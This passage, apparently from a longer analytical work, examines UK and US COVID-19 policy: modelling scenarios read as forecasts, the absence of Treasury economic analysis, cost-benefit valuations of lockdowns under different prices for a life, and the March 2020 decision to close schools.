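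Ministers and journalists often missed the distinction between scenarios and predictions, which caused the modellers a lot of trouble in the autumn of 2020. Between 9 and 19 October, four academic groups ran their models for SPI-M-O, the sub-group of SAGE that handled modelling. They were helping officials prepare for a bad winter, so they assumed that people would mix more in the cold months and that the government would add no restrictions beyond those in place in early October. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) reports a peak of around 2,000 deaths a day in December. It warns that the scenarios are "not precise predictions" and that the models are very uncertain beyond six weeks.

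On 31 October, Whitty and Vallance showed these curves at the press conference where Boris Johnson announced England's second lockdown. The highest peaked at just over 4,000 deaths a day. Johnson told viewers that no responsible prime minister could "ignore the message of those figures". He said deaths could run at "several thousand a day" unless the government acted, and that there was "no alternative" to a lockdown.

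Johnson was technically describing a scenario, because he said "unless we act", but the curves left out the three-tier system of local restrictions that the government had already introduced in mid-October. Robert Cuffe, the BBC's head of statistics, explained this two days after Johnson spoke, on a live page by Turner, Clayton and colleagues (2020). He noted that the most pessimistic model projected about 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, when the actual average was 215.

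By then many people had taken the curve for a forecast. On the evening of the announcement, the BBC (2020) reported that one model "forecasts up to 4,000 deaths a day" if the government took no action. The Daily Mail called the figure an "apocalyptic forecast" that had "already been proved wrong", in a headline recorded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *INQ000212171* (2023). Ferguson complained to the Inquiry that critics had portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". Whitty said that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions".

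Whitty's defence is fair to the modellers' paper, but less so to the press conference. A viewer who saw a curve rising to 4,000 and then heard that there was no alternative could hardly have known that the curve assumed away the tiers, and could not easily have found out. Johnson also claimed that the virus was spreading faster than the government's "reasonable worst case scenario". The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* that the public had not seen the data and assumptions behind that scenario. Vallance (2020) assured the regulator in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* that SAGE's advice was "just one input" into ministers' decisions, though Johnson had made it sound otherwise six days earlier.

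Some of the criticism was deserved for other reasons. The press conference also showed shorter-range projections, the kind SPI-M-O recommended for understanding the near future. The Jersey Evening Post reported that these contained errors and that corrected versions lowered the top-end figures, which had been nearly 9,000 hospital admissions and 1,400 deaths a day.

None of this shows that the second lockdown was a mistake. Cuffe pointed out that actual deaths were only slightly below the most optimistic model's projection, which was itself a very high number of deaths over the winter. Johnson could have made a decent case for lockdown from the lower projections if he had also said what he thought the country should be willing to give up to prevent those deaths.

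### Models built for other purposes

The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg argues on the Lex-Atlas website that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for its purpose, and that a model adequate for one purpose can be useless for another. In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard apply this idea to models that inform public decisions, and suggest that the public might take part in the value judgements involved in building those models.

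Pessimistic models, such as the October scenarios, are the right tool for a hospital manager planning for winter. She wants to know how bad things could plausibly get, because a few hundred empty beds do much less harm than a few hundred patients without a bed. But a minister deciding on a lockdown needs to compare what will probably happen with and without it. If he uses the worst case for "without", he will exaggerate how many deaths the lockdown prevents.

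Winsberg also thinks the Imperial model was too pessimistic. This is difficult to test, since governments tend to avoid a policy once a model projects that millions will die under it. But Sweden and some American states, such as Florida, imposed fairly mild restrictions. He compares what happened there with the projections of the Imperial model, or close relatives of it, for mild restrictions, and finds that the models mostly overestimated both the number of deaths and how quickly they would come.

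Defenders of Report 9 reply that its no-action figure assumed no "spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", whereas people everywhere did change their behaviour. Winsberg grants this is true, "even if extremely convenient". Edmunds described models as "relatively crude tools", and Ferguson told the Inquiry that modellers rarely try to predict how people will change their behaviour, "largely because we don't have a good quantitative and predictive understanding" of it.

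Assuming that people would not change their behaviour on their own may have been reasonable for modellers, but it gave ministers the wrong comparison for judging a lockdown. A lockdown's benefit depends on how much it changes what people would have done without orders, and by mid-March many frightened people were already staying at home. The no-action scenario shows how dangerous the virus was, but not how many deaths a legal order would prevent.

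Winsberg rejects the idea that a model deserves praise because its pessimism prompts useful action. He quotes epidemiologists who speculate that a "doomsday prediction" may encourage people to wash their hands or spur leaders into action. But governments consult models partly to learn whether the benefits of changing people's behaviour outweigh the harms. A modeller who exaggerates the danger to get people to stay at home takes that decision away from others who might weigh things differently. Report 9 contains no evidence that Ferguson's team did this, and they stated their main assumptions openly.

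Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released *CovidSim Report 9*, a set of files that anyone can use to reproduce the report's main British results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the numbers were made up, but reproducing the results doesn't test the assumptions behind them. In *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, Nguyen (2024) argues that advisers supporting a policy decision shouldn't present a model's raw output as a direct projection.

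### The missing economic analysis

SAGE and its modellers left economics to the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, says in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023) that her staff never estimated the losses in jobs or economic activity from a lockdown, or from not having one. This was true of all three lockdowns and of the "circuit breaker" that scientists wanted in September 2020.

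She thought such an estimate was impossible. Estimating the cost of a lockdown requires knowing what would have happened without it, and nobody knew how far the virus would have spread or how many customers would have avoided restaurants voluntarily. Economic models also rely on past relationships, such as the one between output and unemployment, and the pandemic was disrupting these. The same restriction also had different effects at different times, because people and businesses adapted.

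These are good reasons to distrust any single figure. But the epidemiologists faced much the same problem, since they didn't know how people would behave without a lockdown either. They made an assumption and published a scenario. Treasury economists could have done the same, for example by estimating what a lockdown would cost if frightened customers had already cut their spending by a tenth or a third. Ministers would have had to treat the results cautiously, as they should have treated Report 9. Hallett also notes that the Treasury didn't use SAGE's behavioural scientists, although Lombardelli named behaviour as one of the biggest obstacles.

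The Treasury did a good deal of narrower work. Its staff tracked card spending and restaurant bookings, and estimated how many parents would have to stop working if schools closed. HM Treasury's *Module 9* (2025), a submission to the Inquiry, adds that over the course of the pandemic its staff developed a model of labour supply, bought a model of individual firms, and explored how the epidemic and the economy affected each other. The government therefore had some economic modelling, but ministers lacked a comparison of the total cost of locking down with that of not doing so.

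The lack of economic analysis could bias decisions against lockdown as well as for it. A Treasury briefing on the circuit breaker advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" and said that further measures were likely to be "catastrophic". It didn't analyse what would happen to the economy if there were no circuit breaker and infections kept rising. Lombardelli told the Inquiry that other papers may have covered this, but anyone who relied on the briefing alone would have seen only the economic harm of acting.

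Johnson was dissatisfied too, and wrote in an October 2020 strategy update, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". He also asked what the government would achieve by "smashing up the economy" if it had no idea how many times it would have to do so. His former adviser Dominic Cummings told the Inquiry that the Treasury "could not and would not" produce a full cost-benefit analysis. Cummings had fallen out with much of the government by then, but Ben Warner, another adviser, made a similar criticism, calling the lack of economic modelling "the biggest absence throughout the pandemic".

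Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett concludes that this confidence was misplaced. She heard evidence, contrary to Lombardelli's view, that a single model could combine the epidemic with the economy, and she recommends that the government try to develop one.

Such a model would still leave out whatever its builders decided not to count. Report 9 treated schools as places where children infect each other, and noted that closing them may also keep nurses at home with their own children. The Treasury's analysis counted the effect of school closures on parents' ability to work. Neither included a figure for the learning children would lose.

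## How does the verdict on a lockdown change when the values change?

Economists outside government attempted the comparison that the Treasury never gave ministers. They put a money value on the deaths that restrictions prevented and set it against the income people lost. Some concluded that the restrictions of spring 2020 were worth trillions of dollars, and others that their costs far exceeded their benefits. Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, reviewed studies of the 2020 lockdowns and found that their estimates of costs and effects were roughly similar, but the value they assigned to a prevented death varied much more.

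### Putting a price on health

Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. If a drug gives a patient four more years at half of full health, she gains two QALYs. England's health service uses QALYs to decide what to buy. According to the review *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, the service has an explicit threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so this drug would probably pass if it cost £40,000 per patient.

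American agencies more often use the value of a statistical life. The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020) explains it with an example. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure summarizes what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety, though many people take it for the price that the government puts on somebody's life.

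A 25-year-old who dies loses many more QALYs than an 85-year-old, but most US agencies assign the same $10 million value to preventing either death. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal for COVID-19, which mostly kills old people.

### The British lockdown at two prices

Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID-19*, applied the health service's own methods to the UK's first lockdown. David Miles is an economist at Imperial College London, where Neil Ferguson's team had produced Report 9. In the case most favourable to lockdown, he and his co-authors assumed that it had prevented 440,000 deaths. That is roughly the death toll in Report 9's no-action scenario, minus the people who died anyway. They also assumed that each of those people would otherwise have had ten more QALYs. At £30,000 per QALY, the benefit is

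440,000 × 10 × £30,000 = £132 billion.

To estimate the cost, they started from forecasts of how much national output would fall in 2020. They attributed two-thirds of the fall, or £200 billion, to the lockdown, since frightened people would have spent less anyway. On these figures, the lockdown cost £68 billion more than it was worth.

But the Treasury's guidance on appraising government policies valued a QALY at £60,000. At that price the benefit doubles to £264 billion and the lockdown comes out £64 billion ahead. The verdict changes at

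£200 billion ÷ 4.4 million QALYs ≈ £45,000 per QALY.

Two ministers could therefore agree on the number of deaths and the amount of lost output but disagree about whether the lockdown was worthwhile, because one would pay £40,000 for a year of healthy life and the other would pay £50,000.

Miles and colleagues defended the lower price as consistent with how governments have made decisions about cancer, heart disease and diabetes for decades. They saw no reason to treat COVID-19 differently. This is a strong argument. If the health service refuses a woman a cancer drug because it costs £50,000 per QALY, she could fairly ask why a year of a COVID patient's life is worth more than a year of hers.

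A decent reply, though, is that the threshold helps the health service get the most health from a fixed budget, where buying an expensive drug leaves less to spend on other patients. The income lost in a lockdown mostly wouldn't have gone to hospitals. People would have spent it on restaurants, holidays and rent, so it makes more sense to ask how much of that spending they would give up for a longer life. Miles could answer that a poorer country will eventually have less to spend on hospitals too, but that requires a further estimate and doesn't show that £30,000 is the right threshold for the whole economy.

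The inputs were also uncertain. This table varies them one at a time; the 100,000 deaths in the second row are an invented figure.

| Deaths prevented | Cost | Benefit at £30,000 per QALY | Benefit at £60,000 per QALY | Break-even price per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | £200 billion | £132 billion | £264 billion | £45,000 |
| 100,000 | £200 billion | £30 billion | £60 billion | £200,000 |
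| 440,000 | £127 billion | £132 billion | £264 billion | £29,000 |

If the lockdown prevented only 100,000 deaths, its costs exceeded its benefits at both official prices. Someone who thought £60,000 was the right price would then have to change their mind about the lockdown, even though their values hadn't changed.

The third row uses a revised forecast. The Guardian's *How much did the Covid-19 lockdown really cost the UK?* explained that economists first expected national output to fall by 14% in 2020, but the Bank of England later forecast 9.5%. Two-thirds of the smaller fall is just under £130 billion, slightly less than the £132 billion benefit. The new forecast meant that the lockdown passed even at the health service's price, without any new information about the virus or the value of life.

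That margin is too narrow to support a strong conclusion. The cost estimate left out lost output after 2020, missed cancer treatment and disrupted education, all of which count against the lockdown. And 440,000 is a very generous estimate of the deaths prevented, because it assumes that people would have taken no precautions without an order.

Miles and colleagues also left out a consideration in favour of lockdown, the value of future treatments, as Kent (2020) objected in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*. Someone who avoids infection in April may still catch the virus in December, but by then doctors may know better how to treat her, or she may be about to get a vaccine. Delay is therefore worth something even if the same number of people eventually fall ill. How much depends on how soon better treatments arrive, which nobody knew in the summer of 2020.

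A lockdown can also be better than none and still go on too long. In a study summarised in *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, Rowthorn and colleagues found that a ten-week UK lockdown was optimal only if preventing a death was worth more than £10 million. Under Miles's assumptions, the break-even value was about £450,000 per death prevented. The figures are so far apart partly because the first is the threshold for ten weeks being the best length, while the second is the threshold for the lockdown being better than none.

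### Why an American estimate was so much higher

Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam of the University of Chicago also started from the Imperial model. They projected that three to four months of moderate social distancing in the United States would save 1.7 million lives by October 2020, 630,000 of them because intensive care units would not be overwhelmed. They valued the lives saved at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 for every American household. According to ProMarket, that was more than a third of the country's output in 2019.

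The United States has about five times as many people as the UK, but that explains only part of the gap between $8 trillion and £132 billion. Greenstone and Nigam valued each prevented death at about $4.5 million on average. That is twelve times the value Miles and colleagues used, which was £300,000 at £30,000 per QALY, or about $375,000 at the mid-2020 exchange rate.

If Miles had used it, his £132 billion would have become about £1.6 trillion, roughly eight times the cost of the lockdown. Americans are richer on average than Britons, so they can pay more for safety, but they are nowhere near twelve times as rich. Most of the difference comes from the choice between the price a health service uses to ration treatment and the price economists infer from what people pay to avoid danger.

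Greenstone and Nigam did not estimate the cost of distancing, so their $8 trillion estimate of its benefits can't show by itself that it was worthwhile. In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, Thunström and colleagues (2020) projected that distancing would save 1.24 million lives and cost $7.2 trillion in lost output. Valuing each life at $10 million, they found a net benefit of $5.2 trillion. They also reported that the benefit would disappear if the average value were below $5.85 million. Greenstone and Nigam used $4.5 million, and at that value the policy Thunström and colleagues studied would cost more than the lives it saved were worth.

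### Does a death at 85 count as much as a death at 40?

Much of this disagreement is about age. In the first four months of the American epidemic, about 81% of the people who died of COVID-19 were 65 or over. *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020) compared three ways of valuing those deaths.

Under the first method, every death counts the same, at $10.63 million. Under the second, every year of remaining life counts the same. Robinson and colleagues divided $10.63 million by the years a typical 40-year-old has left, giving less weight to distant years, and got about $455,000 a year. They then multiplied this by the years people of each age could expect to live. Under the third, the value placed on preventing a death rises with a person's age until middle age and then falls, a pattern economists have found in studies of the extra pay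 workers want for dangerous jobs.

| | Every death equal | Every year of life equal | Peak in middle age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death at 5–14 | $10.63 million | $13.37 million | $5.38 million |
| Death at 45–54 | $10.63 million | $9.19 million | $10.72 million |
| Death at 75–84 | $10.63 million | $3.72 million | $8.15 million |
| Death at 85 or over | $10.63 million | $2.03 million | $8.15 million |
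| Average COVID-19 death | $10.63 million | $4.47 million | $8.31 million |
| Net benefit of distancing in Thunström's study | +$6.0 trillion | −$1.7 trillion | +$3.1 trillion |

The distancing policy passes under two of the methods and fails under the third, though all three use the same epidemiology and economic forecast.

If every year of life counts equally, the table treats one child's death as being as bad as the deaths of six or seven people over 85, which many readers will find about right or at least defensible. In the last column, however, a child's death counts for less than an 85-year-old's, and hardly anybody believes that. This happens because the data cover workers aged 18 to 62, so Robinson and colleagues had to assume that children were like 18-year-olds and that the very old were like 62-year-olds.

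Research into what people will pay for safety doesn't give a neutral answer about how to value the lives of older people, the group most at risk. Some studies find that older people will pay less than the middle-aged, and others find that they will pay as much or more. Even if economists could measure this perfectly, a government would still have to decide whether older people's lives should count for less if they would spend less to protect them.

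The American public has already rejected one attempt to value older people's lives less. When the Environmental Protection Agency analysed an air-pollution policy called Clear Skies, it valued the lives of people over 65 at 37% less than those of younger people. Conversable Economist's *Putting Monetary Values on Health Costs of Coronavirus* (2021) recalls the headlines, which included "Seniors on Sale, 37% off" and "What's a Granny Worth?". The agency dropped the discount. Yet the QALY method discounts older lives much more steeply, and the British health service uses it routinely without a similar outcry, perhaps because a QALY sounds less like a price.

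The philosopher John Harris argues that everyone who wants to go on living, whether 17 or 70, stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life. Other philosophers reply that a 17-year-old who dies misses most of what a life normally contains, which a 70-year-old has already experienced.

### What the sums leave out

Miles's calculation counts lost output but not lost liberty. A widower who couldn't visit his daughter for three months lost something even if neither of them lost any money. *Balancing Tradeoffs between Liberties and Lives*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports cost-benefit analysis, lists lost liberties as a cost that is probably large. Economists could estimate that cost by asking people how much they would pay to be allowed out. But some people think the state has no right to confine healthy citizens whatever the total comes to, so putting a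 price on liberty wouldn't answer their objection.

Sums of this kind also hide who loses. Suppose a restriction lowers a waiter's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 and costs him $600 in wages (these figures are invented). An analyst who uses the standard value of $10 million per life values his extra safety at $1,000 and records him as $400 better off. But if he is poor, he might have been willing to pay only $300 for that safety, which would leave him $300 worse off by his own reckoning. Robinson makes this point in The Regulatory Review and wants analysts to report who gains and who loses alongside the total. That would have mattered in 2020, when office workers could stay at home on full pay and waiters could not.

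Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method itself involves value judgements. The method assumes that each person is the best judge of her own welfare, and that society's welfare is the sum of the effects on individuals. Analysts also have to decide which individuals to count. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* points out that the usual American figure mainly reflects the preferences of people who have jobs. The figure leaves out children and future generations, who will live with the consequences longest.

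The philosopher John Broome makes a more basic objection in *How to value a person's life*. A 1-in-10 chance of dying is a thousand times as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance, but the money people want to accept a risk doesn't rise in proportion. You might accept $1,000 to take the smaller risk, but you probably wouldn't accept $10 million to be killed, and perhaps no sum would be enough. Broome compares money used this way to a measuring rod that keeps changing length.

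The problem is worse for COVID-19 than for air pollution, because the risks were so large. Report 9's no-action scenario implies that a woman over 80 had about a 7.5% chance of dying from the virus. Valuing a statistical life at $10 million implies that she would be willing to pay $750,000 to avoid that risk, which is more money than most people have. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that income limits what people can pay to avoid large risks, and suggest that the standard figure may therefore be too high for studies that compare an uncontrolled epidemic with full suppression.

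In *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, the physician Ari Joffe, who opposed lockdowns, recommends measuring wellbeing instead of money. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and one point on that scale for one year is a wellbeing year, or WELLBY. Healthy people typically answer 8, and people who are indifferent between living and dying answer about 2, so a year of healthy life is worth six WELLBYs. WELLBYs capture joy, status and satisfying work, which QALYs miss.

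The WELLBY can also give great weight to small losses. If three months of lockdown lowered life satisfaction by half a point across 65 million people, the total loss would be about 8 million WELLBYs, the same as if 135,000 people each died ten healthy years early. (The half point is invented, and some of any real fall would come from the epidemic rather than the lockdown.) The new unit doesn't settle whether this shows how much harm a lockdown does or shows that mild unhappiness, however many people share it, shouldn't be added up and weighed against deaths, and readers will disagree about that.

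The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doesn't measure a lockdown's effects in a single unit. In *Covid Heterodoxy in Three Layers* (2021), he argues that some activities have a special role in making life worth living, and that reducing risk isn't always good when it severely suppresses them. He thinks we have a particular responsibility not to narrow the lives open to the young. He would have slowed the virus, especially to protect hospitals, with measures less destructive of everything else. This describes many people's moral views better than a sum of harms and benefits does. But a minister who accepted all of it would still have to decide which measures are too destructive, and without numbers she could more easily fool herself about how much she is giving up.

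Robinson and colleagues applied all three valuations of age to a projection by Acemoglu and colleagues that a uniform lockdown would save 8.7 million lives at a cost of $2.15 trillion. The benefits were at least eighteen times the cost under each valuation. Calculation is still useful here because anyone who accepted the projection could support the lockdown over doing nothing without first deciding how much an old person's life should count. But other researchers expected a lockdown to save far fewer lives.

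### How many deaths did lockdowns prevent?

Estimates of deaths prevented depend on what people would have done without a lockdown, so Report 9's no-action scenario is a poor baseline. *Are We Better-Off?*, a study of Australia's lockdown, warns that cost-benefit studies that use such a baseline greatly overstate the benefits.

Baroness Hallett reported modelling in which starting the UK's first lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a cut of 48%. This is plausible, because the virus spread fast enough in Report 9's model for a week's delay to more than double the epidemic.

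Critics object that people had already begun to change their behaviour that week. On 16 March Johnson asked everybody to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact, and many people did. If the virus was spreading more slowly as a result, an earlier legal order would have prevented fewer deaths than the model implies. Hallett thought that a lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the government had brought in milder restrictions sooner. Her figure is evidence that the delay led to more deaths, but it doesn't measure how many deaths the lockdown prevented overall or show whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

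The Royal Society's 2023 review, *COVID-19: Examining the Effectiveness of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, covered a large body of research on distancing and lockdowns. It found that these measures were repeatedly associated with lower transmission, and that stricter measures had larger effects. Most of this research was observational, comparing places and periods that differed in more than their rules. The review excluded social and economic costs by design, so it can't show whether lockdowns were justified, although some newspapers treated it as a verdict on that question.

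Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached a very different conclusion in *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023). They pooled studies of deaths and estimated that the average lockdown in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 mortality by 3.2%, compared with a mild policy that relied largely on recommendations. By their calculation, lockdowns prevented about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States.

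Epidemiologists severely criticised the work when an earlier version appeared in 2022. The work counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, so a mask rule could qualify, and it excluded studies that used epidemic models to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The broad definition makes it hard to know which policy the 3.2% describes. Excluding the modelling studies is easier to defend, since the models often assumed that people would take no voluntary precautions, but it left the estimate dependent on fairly few studies, which disagreed with one another.

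The Royal Society and Herby's team could both be partly right. A drop in contacts reduces transmission whether people stay at home out of fear or because of the law, and the legal order may have caused only some of the drop.

A newer analysis suggests that international data can't settle whether restrictions helped. Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel (2024), in *Epidemic Outcomes Following Government Responses to COVID-19*, ran nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries, varying the policies, outcomes and methods. Outcomes improved after stricter policies in 42% of the models and got worse in the rest. Governments tended to tighten restrictions when an outbreak was already getting worse, so this result doesn't show that restrictions were useless. But with results this divided, a researcher could easily find a model to support either side.

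Effects also varied within a single country. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* estimated that Israel's first lockdown prevented 1,022 deaths and that the second prevented 1,970 at about half the cost. That is roughly $10.6 million per death prevented for the first and $3 million for the second. If we value preventing a death at $4.47 million, as Robinson's second method does, only the second lockdown was worth its cost. Vaccination cost about $61,000 per death prevented, so few disagreements about values would affect the case for it.

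If people would have stayed at home without a lockdown, they would also have stopped going to restaurants, so the lockdown prevented fewer deaths but also caused less of the economic damage. According to the Cato Institute paper, voluntary distancing had a much larger effect than policy on both disease and the economy. Someone who accepts this should shrink both sides of Miles's sum, rather than lower only the estimate of deaths prevented and declare the lockdown a catastrophe. The loss of liberty remains, because it comes largely from the legal order itself, but the sum never included it.

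### Whose weights did governments use?

British and American governments rarely published how much weight they gave to different values in their decisions. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health and was Anthony Fauci's boss, later gave a blunt account of the weights health officials used. He spoke at a July 2023 convention in Gettysburg run by Braver Angels, a group that brings political opponents together to talk. The group's *Can we fix what COVID broke?* describes an audience split equally between liberals and conservatives.

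Collins was debating Wilk Wilkinson, who ran a trucking business in Minnesota and thought the restrictions had hurt his company and his children. According to Townhall's *Huh?* (2024), an opinion column, Collins said public health people attach "infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life". The New American, which carried the same column, quotes him as adding that they attach "a zero value" to whether this disrupts people's lives, ruins the economy and keeps children out of school.

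Nobody literally places infinite value on preventing a death. If anyone did, they would have to make all hospital staff wear the pressurised suits that John Dupré described, and they would have to ban cars. Collins was presumably describing what health officials habitually pay attention to. A health official hears about deaths every day and expects people to blame her for them, while somebody else deals with bankruptcies. Collins told Braver Angels that he and his colleagues felt they had to find ways to save lives "or we will never be able to forgive ourselves".

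Collins was one official recalling events three years later, in front of people he was trying to win over, so his remark doesn't establish what every adviser thought in 2020. Still, he had little to gain by exaggerating his own side's mistake, and his description fits J. B. Pritzker's question to his experts in Illinois about how to save the most lives. In a later interview, Science Friday's *Former NIH Director Reflects On Public Mistrust In Science* (2024), Collins said he had come to see why advice that suited New York seemed a poor fit for Wilkinson's small town.

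A government could have found out what weights its citizens would choose. Within weeks of the first lockdown in the Netherlands, Niek Mouter and colleagues asked about 30,000 people which of eight restrictions the government should relax (*Public Participation in Crisis Policymaking*, 2021). Participants saw the estimated effects of each choice, including the extra pressure on hospitals, so they couldn't treat reopening as harmless.

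Participants wanted to relax some restrictions, but not so far that hospitals became badly overloaded. Many favoured reopening businesses such as hairdressers first. They disliked exemptions for particular groups because they thought these would divide the country. The researchers calculated from participants' choices that they gave preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 the same weight as preventing 168 among people over 70.

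That ratio lies between the results of two methods that Robinson and colleagues compared. Counting every death equally would make it 100 to 100, while counting every year of life equally would make preventing 100 deaths among people around 50 worth about as much as preventing 250 among people around 80. The Dutch participants thought that age mattered, but less than a strict count of years implies. Most of them had volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in politics or worried about the virus, though the researchers also surveyed a representative sample of the population.

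Public preferences may be distorted. In *Moralization of Covid-19 Health Response*, Maja Graso and colleagues (2021) found that Americans judged the same harms, such as deaths, public shaming and police abuse of power, more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to protect people from COVID-19 than when they resulted from efforts to protect the economy or reduce traffic deaths. In a second experiment, New Zealanders rated research proposals as worse when they questioned continuing the country's strategy of eliminating the virus than when they questioned abandoning it, although both kinds of proposal contained the same information about methods.

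The second result is more troubling because the quality of a study's methods doesn't depend on whose policy its findings cast doubt on. The first has a more innocent explanation, which is that participants may have thought fighting the virus would do more good than the other efforts and so would justify more harm. But if the public tolerates deaths from a restriction more readily than deaths from a disease, it will be less likely to demand that the government count both kinds of death.

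For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries. Many respondents were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health. People who were more exposed to health risks were more willing, and economically disadvantaged people were less willing. Respondents' answers also shifted when the researchers gave them new information. These results count against the idea that most people would never trade away civil liberties, although what people accept in a survey may differ from what they will put up with for months.

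Willingness to give up liberties also declined as the pandemic went on, before levelling off. A government that correctly guessed in March 2020 how its citizens weighed liberties against other goals could therefore have been wrong by the following winter unless it checked. Checking could be quick, as the Dutch consultation took about a week.

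## Who closed the schools, on what evidence, and at what cost?

Children ran very little risk from COVID-19, so the decision to close schools depended heavily on how much their education mattered compared with other people's health. *No causal effect of school closures in Japan* (Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa, 2021) reports that 173 countries had closed their schools by April 2020, affecting 84% of the world's enrolled pupils. Most of these governments acted within a few weeks, before anyone knew how readily children spread the virus. Closures that continued or returned after autumn 2020 need a different defence, because researchers by then knew much more about the risks and the harms.

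### Three days in March

SAGE first considered closing schools on 4 February 2020. Closures can work well against influenza, because children mix a lot and often have less immunity than adults. In his oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*20 October 2025*, 2025), Chris Whitty explained why SAGE expected closures to work less well against the new virus. Adults had no immunity to it either, so children would probably account for a smaller share of infections than with influenza. Each round of infection also took longer, so schools would have to stay shut for longer to have the same effect.

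For six weeks SAGE treated school closure as a late resort. The *Ninth Witness Statement of Professor Sir Christopher Whitty* (2025) includes an email of 15 March 2020 in which Whitty placed closure "at the emergency brake end" of the options and saw no need for it before Easter. The next day SAGE still considered closure one of the less effective single measures. On 18 March it advised the government to close schools nationally as soon as practicable.

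The modellers still expected closing schools to cut R by only 10% to 20%. But they now thought that London might run out of intensive care beds by early April, and that the restrictions announced on 16 March would leave R somewhere around 1. Near that level, a small cut can decide whether the epidemic grows or shrinks. If R was 1.1, infections would more than double over ten rounds of transmission. A 20% cut would bring R down to 0.88, and infections would instead fall by almost three-quarters. If R was 1.3, the same cut would leave it at 1.04 and the epidemic would keep growing. The modellers said they didn't know how likely closure was to push R below 1.

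This was a good reason to close schools if keeping intensive care from overflowing came before everything else. SAGE had agreed on 16 March to base its advice on what the NHS needed. Its behavioural scientists had already warned that closures would be "highly disruptive" and would fall hardest on poorer families, some of whom relied on free school meals. Whitty says that he pointed out the harm to children from February and that nobody disputed it, but SAGE did not estimate its size. Whitty assumed that the Department for Education would study this, but can't recall seeing any such work.

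The department did not begin planning for closures until after 16 March, according to evidence reported by Tes, an education magazine. The BBC's headline was *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*. At a hearing recorded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *14 October 2025* (2025), counsel asked Gavin Williamson, who was education secretary when the schools closed, whether this was "an extraordinary dereliction of duty", and he did not agree that it was. Whitty was confident that ministers had had enough warning, partly because China, Italy and Ireland had already closed their schools.

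In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon and her education secretary, John Swinney, decided to close schools in conversations outside cabinet. According to The Herald, Swinney explained that officials had told him on 17 March what SAGE was expected to conclude the next day. He also said pupils and staff were already staying away, and schools were in danger of becoming unsafe.

Baroness Hallett found that the UK government had made a hasty decision to close schools, with limited evidence that closures would curb infections, according to the Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*. None of the UK's four governments assessed the effects in detail beforehand. She accepted that many decision-makers may have felt they had no time to do so in March, but thought they should have commissioned assessments earlier or as soon as they could afterwards.

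Ministers exempted vulnerable children and the children of key workers from the school closures. SAGE had advised that closing schools would still have most of its benefit if a small number of pupils attended.

### Why people wanted schools shut

Classrooms seemed frightening in March 2020. Many epidemic diseases, including flu, are especially dangerous to young children, and early reports that COVID-19 wasn't were based on a few weeks of data. Even parents who believed those reports could worry that their child would infect a grandmother or a father having chemotherapy. Whitty thinks these fears would have made it difficult to keep schools running normally in the first wave, regardless of the models' estimates of R.

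Teachers had their own reasons for wanting schools closed. A child who caught the virus would probably recover quickly, but a 60-year-old teacher might not. *Schooling amidst a pandemic in the United States* lists the danger to staff, many of them older or with existing illnesses, among the reasons most states closed their schools. People who could work from home were in a poor position to tell school staff that they were overreacting.

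Some parents still wanted schools closed after the first wave. *Survey Responses of School Closures During the COVID-19 Outbreak in Taiwan* (Chao, Hsiao and Cheng, 2022) describes parents calling for closures when infections surged there in May 2021. In a July 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 62% of white parents agreed that schools should reopen for all pupils that autumn, compared with 50% of Hispanic parents and 46% of Black parents. The virus was killing Black and Hispanic Americans at higher rates than white Americans, so many of the more cautious parents had more to fear from it.

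### How much did open schools spread the virus?

Most governments closed schools in the same weeks that they closed pubs and told people to work from home, so it is hard to say which measure reduced infections. Governments also tended to act when cases were already rising, which distorts simple comparisons. The best studies avoid these problems by comparing places or people that differed in little except whether the schools were open.

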